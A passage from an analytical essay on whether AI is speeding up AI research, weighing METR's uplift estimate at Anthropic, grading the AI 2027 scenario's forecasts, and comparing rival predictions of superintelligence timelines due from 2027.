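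This is good evidence that tokens and lines of code exaggerate uplift, but weaker evidence against faster progress. OpenAI's supply of chips limits how many experiments its researchers can run, so AI may help mainly by choosing better experiments and preparing them more carefully. In that case, each experiment should yield more than before. If each still yields the same, OpenAI faces the bottleneck that METR did not see at Anthropic.

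METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. These tasks are the easiest to train models on, so scores on them may rise faster than models' ability to do the rest of a researcher's job. Newsroom America gives some evidence for this in its account of METR's later judgment tasks, where models designed tests for AI and METR's staff considered none of them useful. If that kind of judgment improves slowly, it will take up a growing share of the remaining research time, and the uplift will level off. The restriction to well-specified tasks will matter much less if judgment improves along with everything else.

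Uplift at Anthropic is not a crux for Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, because he thinks it matters less than the debate suggests whether an intelligence explosion happens. In his introduction to the essay, he wrote that AI will probably be strongly superhuman in most respects soon, with or without an explosion. After METR's report, he questioned whether the explosion was the right thing for people worried about safety to discuss, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026).

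### Data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic's index will become more informative within a year. If the company got a one-time boost, the index should keep rising by about 29 points a year or slow down. If AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the work, the index should start rising faster again. If the pace doubled gradually over twelve months, the index would gain about 43 points, which would be easy to distinguish from 29. For this comparison to work, METR would have to include unreleased models and keep the set of benchmarks the same.

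The dates when employees first got each model could help identify the cause. If AI is responsible, research should speed up some time after a much better model becomes available inside the company. The boost from reasoning training should instead follow large training runs and also appear at developers whose staff have only weak AI assistants. Anthropic could release these dates with a rough measure of progress while keeping its methods secret.

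A company could measure uplift directly by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, the requirement that spoiled METR's second trial. The company would need to measure how much the teams' discoveries improved training, since code output and opinions are poor measures of that. Teams would also share what they learned, so the company would have to keep the trial short or the teams well apart. Even a clear result would show only the difference between two models, but a series of trials could show whether each new model adds more than the last.

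OpenAI and Anthropic could help show whether computing power is becoming the limit by publishing how much progress they get from each experiment, the number of experiments they run and the chips they use. Researchers could also record how they spend their days. If they still spend a third of their former working hours on tasks that AI does not speed up, a tenfold uplift is impossible by Cotra's definition. METR has begun to look for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which AI companies cannot redact.

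## AI 2027's dated forecasts and the rival forecasts for 2027

Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, long before METR could measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and dates each step from coding assistants to superintelligence. Nobody can check most forecasts of fast takeoff until the takeoff happens, but many of this scenario's predictions were for 2025 and 2026.

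### The scenario and its authors' own forecasts

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses each AI to help build the next. AI 2027 tracks how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Much of the routine programming |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 times | |
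| January 2027 | 3 times | Research engineering, almost as well as top experts |
| March 2027 | 4 times | All programming, better than the best people |
| September 2027 | 50 times | AI research, far better than people |
| End of 2027 | | Superintelligence |

In AI 2027, automating all programming gives OpenBrain only a fourfold speed-up, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Much larger gains come once AI also surpasses people at choosing and interpreting experiments. The takeoff is fast, with superintelligence arriving about nine months after AI takes over programming.

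The authors expected slower progress than the story depicts. While writing it, Kokotajlo gave human-level general AI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but during 2025 he moved that date to the end of 2028. The team's forecasting model gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI that is better than people at every kind of programming, and co-author Eli Lifland's personal median was 2030. The authors say the story was close to the date most of them considered most likely.

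A story can reach its ending too early even if each step in it is the most likely one. Suppose a story has ten independent steps. Each most probably takes one month but can take much longer, so the average is two months. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will end the story after ten months. But the ten steps together will most probably take about 19 months, and with a typical skewed distribution, the chance of finishing within ten is below 1%.

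The details of such a story are also unlikely to be right. In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalled that the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that their fictional AIs develop. A wrong detail like this is therefore weak evidence against the authors. The numerical forecasts in their appendices are a better guide to what they believed.

Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021, called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, readers who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral reviewer. AI propaganda has been less effective than the 2021 story suggested. Kokotajlo did not attach probabilities to the story's events, so judgments of its accuracy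 depend on how generously one reads it. He considers *AI 2027* more speculative, because the older story only extended existing trends. *AI 2027* does that for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. A good record on trends is some reason to trust the early part of *AI 2027*, but it is little evidence about the explosion.

### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for its first year. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 0.65.

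| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

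The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The overall figure was therefore calculated by averaging within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. A simple average of all fifteen predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84.

AI's time horizon, the length of programming task it completes 80% of the time, grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the graph published with AI 2027. That graph contained an error, and measured against a corrected curve from the same forecasting model, the time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

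The worst result was for uplift, the number most closely tied to takeoff. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, by their own estimate. It objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of AI's usefulness in the real world. One of the authors replied that company revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The AI Futures Project also said the uplift grade was arguably too harsh. The authors had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 after METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Uplift rose during the year, but only to about where they had originally thought it started.

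The authors then used the overall pace to shift the scenario's dates. From April 2025, it was 21 months to the start of 2027 and 33 months to the end. At 65% of the pace, these become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

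This calculation also stretches a one-year takeoff to a year and a half, which is hard to justify. Takeoff speed depends on how strongly AI research feeds back on itself, and revenue and benchmark scores from 2025 are weak evidence of that. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had medians at the time of about one year and two years respectively, starting from the full automation of programming. Two years is slower than what this debate usually calls fast, so Lifland did not expect a fast takeoff, even though AI 2027 is the best-known scenario of one.

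### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI 2027 forecasts moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. Until August they mostly concerned the "automated coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In November they switched to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.

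| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main observation behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | AI was helping researchers less than the authors had thought |
| Automated coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were doubling faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| Automated coder, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Anthropic's staff reported rising uplift, and AI revenue kept growing |
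| SAR, November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The move to later dates came with a new forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, largely because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the earlier dates partly to new measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold reduction is 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this second change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly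 a third of the total shift.

By August the authors had become dissatisfied with time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether the doubling time would keep shrinking. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate programming uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, guessed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

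5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo thought staff probably overestimate their uplift, but that this would not change the doubling time much unless the bias had been growing significantly. He still chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. His overall median was still earlier than May 2028, partly because the full model lets AI speed up its own development.

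The August update also added a delay before many software improvements take effect, because developers have to train a new AI model to benefit from them. The forecasting model had previously let all improvements take effect at once. The delay made very fast takeoffs less likely, so the update moved dates and takeoff speed in opposite directions.

### The surprise of November

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The extra pace is 0.9, so the simplest way to combine METR's numbers is

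1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Applying the 80% to the growth factor's logarithm gives 1.9^0.8 = 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7. The uncertainty in METR's numbers affects the result much more than the choice of formula does. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3, which would make AI's contribution 1.24 or 2.6.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), when the team reproduced the scenario in its current model, overall progress did not reach 1.7 times the old pace until about April 2027. Reality would then be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's speed-up of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is a different measure, because it covers only algorithms, while overall progress also depends on computing power. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.7.

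In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The model may have been wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model would go from odds of 4 to 96 to odds of 40 to 96, or a 29% chance that the speed-up was really that large. The authors moved much further, which makes sense only if they doubted their model or considered METR's evidence much stronger than this.

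They then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolate AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the uplift gained from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
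| Extrapolate the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from a method that needs particular care, because it keeps only the simulated futures that match an observation. If the model produced 10,000 futures and fewer than 4% matched, the new forecast would rest on fewer than 400. In those futures, AI was already unusually good at research in 2026, and the model had given them a low probability. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted date later, because the remaining simulations accelerated less sharply.

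All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 if developers do not deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. The second forecast is more informative about takeoff because it implies that AI would probably need months, rather than years, to go from automating its own research to surpassing experts at virtually all other cognitive tasks.

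### Responsiveness or a model that constrains too little

The authors can fairly claim that they revised their forecasts because the evidence changed. They published their medians and reasons each time, and the revisions went in both directions. In February they listed the indicators they would watch in 2026, including uplift studies, company revenue and time horizons. Their model made a testable forecast by giving an event less than a 4% chance, and they admitted the miss within a week of METR's report. They then looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

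The objection to these forecasts is that their model leaves too much to judgment. Critics, including nostalgebraist, argued that the version behind *AI 2027* mainly turned its makers' assumptions into numbers. If so, it could not persuade anyone who did not already expect an intelligence explosion. The later version still depends on quantities that nobody can measure well, such as the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. In August all three of its methods gave similar dates, which its authors found encouraging. But they had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

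In April the authors called time horizons the best single piece of evidence about the automation of programming, but in August they preferred uplift. The choice between them affects how accurate the scenario now seems.

| Scenario's figure for the end of 2026 | Latest comparable figure |
|---|---|
| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | $68 billion a year, at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter |
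| AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast | About 2.4 times, if METR is right and algorithms used to provide half of progress |
| AI completes 80% of programming tasks that take people about three working weeks | Roughly one working day |

The last figure is an estimate. GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time at tasks that take about a working week. If its horizon at 80% success is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's was, that horizon is about seven hours. That is four doublings short of three working weeks, or more than a year at the recent pace. Time horizons were on schedule in February, but staying on schedule required the doubling time to keep shrinking, and it hasn't shrunk enough. The gap is larger for real work. Naam calculates that the horizon implied by the original scenario is 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured inside the company, and 114 times as long as Google's.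 Part of this larger gap may come from the error in the original graph.

METR itself says that it can't measure long time horizons reliably, and in August the old method gave about the same date as the new ones, so it would be unfair to conclude that the authors dropped time horizons because these had begun to look bad. But progress is ahead of the scenario's schedule on uplift and well behind it on time horizons, so saying only that reality is ahead of *AI 2027* leaves out a serious disagreement between the indicators.

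One test of whether a forecaster changes their mind too much is to add up the squares of all their changes in probability, including the last change to 0% or 100% when the question is resolved. For a well-calibrated person who starts at probability p, the sum should be p × (1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for someone who starts at 50%. Suppose that person falls to 20% and then rises to 55%. Those two changes contribute 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, and by the same rule the rest should contribute about 0.25. The total of 0.46 is nearly twice the average, which is suspicious but could easily happen on a single question. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions, so in a few years anyone could apply this test to many of its questions.

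Most of these revisions concern dates, and the team could be wrong about 2027 but right about takeoff. A SAR that arrived in 2027 but took ten years to produce superintelligence would count against the fast view much more than one that arrived in 2032 and took four months.

### Objections to superintelligence in 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's progress has accelerated but argues that people infer too much from it. Those who expect superintelligence to take longer often agree that AI could soon automate AI research, but they doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in everything else, because developers would still have to collect data from other fields. METR did not study the step from automating AI research to surpassing experts in other fields, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds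 about it.

Tadepalli offers another possible cause for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift. That would still leave a factor of about 1.5 (1.9 / 1.24) unexplained. This is a reason to lower the estimate of 1.7, but not to dismiss it.

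Third, he calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3 times. GPT-5.2 was already a useful programming assistant, so the uplift over no AI must be larger. The answers are still hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift, unless Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI.

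Google DeepMind's recovery may also count against a very fast takeoff. Tadepalli points out that the company's public models were far behind in the spring and had roughly caught up by November, although its results on automating research looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If better internal models were already the main cause of progress, the companies that had them should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli concedes that the gap between unreleased models could still be large.

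Mowshowitz's position is between Tadepalli's and the AI Futures Project's. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

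Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", roughly an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners across most fields, would exist by early 2027, which is earlier than any of these forecasters predicted. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls for a more precise one with intermediate steps that people could check. It also says the prediction is unlikely to come true.

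### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil compared their expectations in a conversation that Patel published on 27 November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even the lower probability warranted serious plans.

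Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate greatly after that, and weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

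These are bold predictions for a sceptic, but they can't do much to show which of the two men is right. Kokotajlo expects at least as much from AI in 2027, so success would fit both views. Failure would suggest that both had overestimated AI's practical skills, and it would count more against Kokotajlo's view if he expects superintelligence that year.

Their odds on an explosion before 2029 are more useful. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 55%, the other forecaster's is 20%, and a reader finds the two men equally credible. If the explosion happens by then, the likelihood ratio in Kokotajlo's favour is 0.55 / 0.20 = 2.75, and the reader should put 73% on his view. If it does not, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56, and the reader should put 36% on it. Two more years without an explosion would therefore cause Kokotajlo to lose some credibility but would not refute him.

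The table lists the main forecasts that fall due from 2027. Christiano's and Patel's, which rest on other arguments, are included for comparison.

| Forecast | Due | Would failure embarrass its holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI exists | Early 2027 | Yes, though the vague definition leaves room for argument |
| *AI 2027*: AI outdoes people at all programming | March 2027 | Hardly, since the authors' medians were later |
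| Christiano: a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | November 2027 | No, since he thinks it more likely not to happen |
| AI Futures Project: a SAR arrives | End of 2027 | Yes, because all the authors consider it likely and have just revised their dates |
| AI Futures Project: a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | End of 2027 | No, at odds this close to even |
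| Tadepalli: no superintelligence | End of 2027 | Yes, if superintelligence arrives |
| Erdil: AI beats any game on Steam and robots fold laundry at human speed | End of 2027 | Somewhat, but it would not damage his case against an explosion |
| Kokotajlo: an explosion is more likely than not | End of 2028 | Somewhat |
| Erdil: about a 20% chance of the same explosion | End of 2028 | Somewhat, if the explosion happens |
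| Patel: AI matches the best AI researchers | About the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | Yes |
| Erdil: an even chance of full automation | 2040 | Only if it comes very much earlier or later |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts apply only if developers do not deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. The condition is sensible because the forecasters want a slowdown and should not lose credibility if they get one. But companies already delay some models for safety reasons, and the two sides could disagree about whether such delays are substantial. The forecasters could prevent this dispute by saying now how long a delay would lead them to withdraw the forecasts.

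They will also need a way to tell whether a SAR exists, since no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to find out. Answers to questions like the one OpenAI asked its staff are a rough measure. If researchers would give up nearly all their human colleagues to keep the newest models, the forecast is close to coming true. In the autumn of 2026, the median answer at OpenAI was 40%.
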